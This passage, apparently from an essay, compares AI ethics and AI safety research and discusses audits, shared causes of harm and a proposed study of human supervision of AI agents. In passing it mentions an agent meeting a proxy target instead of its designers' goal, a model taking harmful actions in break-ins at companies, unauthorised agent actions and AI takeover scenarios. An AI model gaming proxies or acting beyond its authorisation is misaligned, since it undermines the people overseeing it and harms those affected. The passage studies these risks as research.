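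Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the subjects of ethics and safety papers, and found a good deal in common. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and safety papers more with risks from future capabilities. The maps therefore show that the two groups of researchers are mostly separate, but this doesn't mean they work on separate problems.

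Kasirzadeh has argued that present harms could add up to a catastrophe. On this view, manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption might gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived, even if no AI system tries to take over. Reducing present harms would then also reduce catastrophic risk, and an audit would deserve credit for both. But this scenario, like a takeover, depends on a long chain of assumptions. Critics who dismiss a takeover for that reason should be just as careful about citing accumulated harm to justify more audits.

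Brauner and Chan argued for cooperation because present and future harms share causes, one of which is that developers cannot reliably make AI systems do what they intend. Their example was the hospital algorithm, which predicted cost instead of need. The agent with the bucket over its head similarly met a target that only stood in for what its designers wanted. Brauner and Chan proposed four measures that would help with both kinds of harm: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and a shift of spending from capability to safety and social impact.

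However, some work helps one side at the other's expense. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper on competing meanings of "AI alignment", gave the example of research that stops language models from making things up. This research reduces false information, a present harm, but it also makes models more competent, and people who fear an AI takeover may object to that unless specific precautions come with it.

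The break-ins at real companies better show where the two kinds of research meet. They involved a model that would take harmful actions, a faulty test environment and instructions that wrongly described the situation. Explaining them requires a sociotechnical study, even though the worry is loss of control. For instance, a team could have office staff supervise AI agents for a month and count how many unauthorised actions the staff catch. The experiment would give a clear answer before the grant ended, and that answer would be useful to a firm that lets an agent run its hiring today and to anyone who wants to know whether people could stop a much more capable agent.
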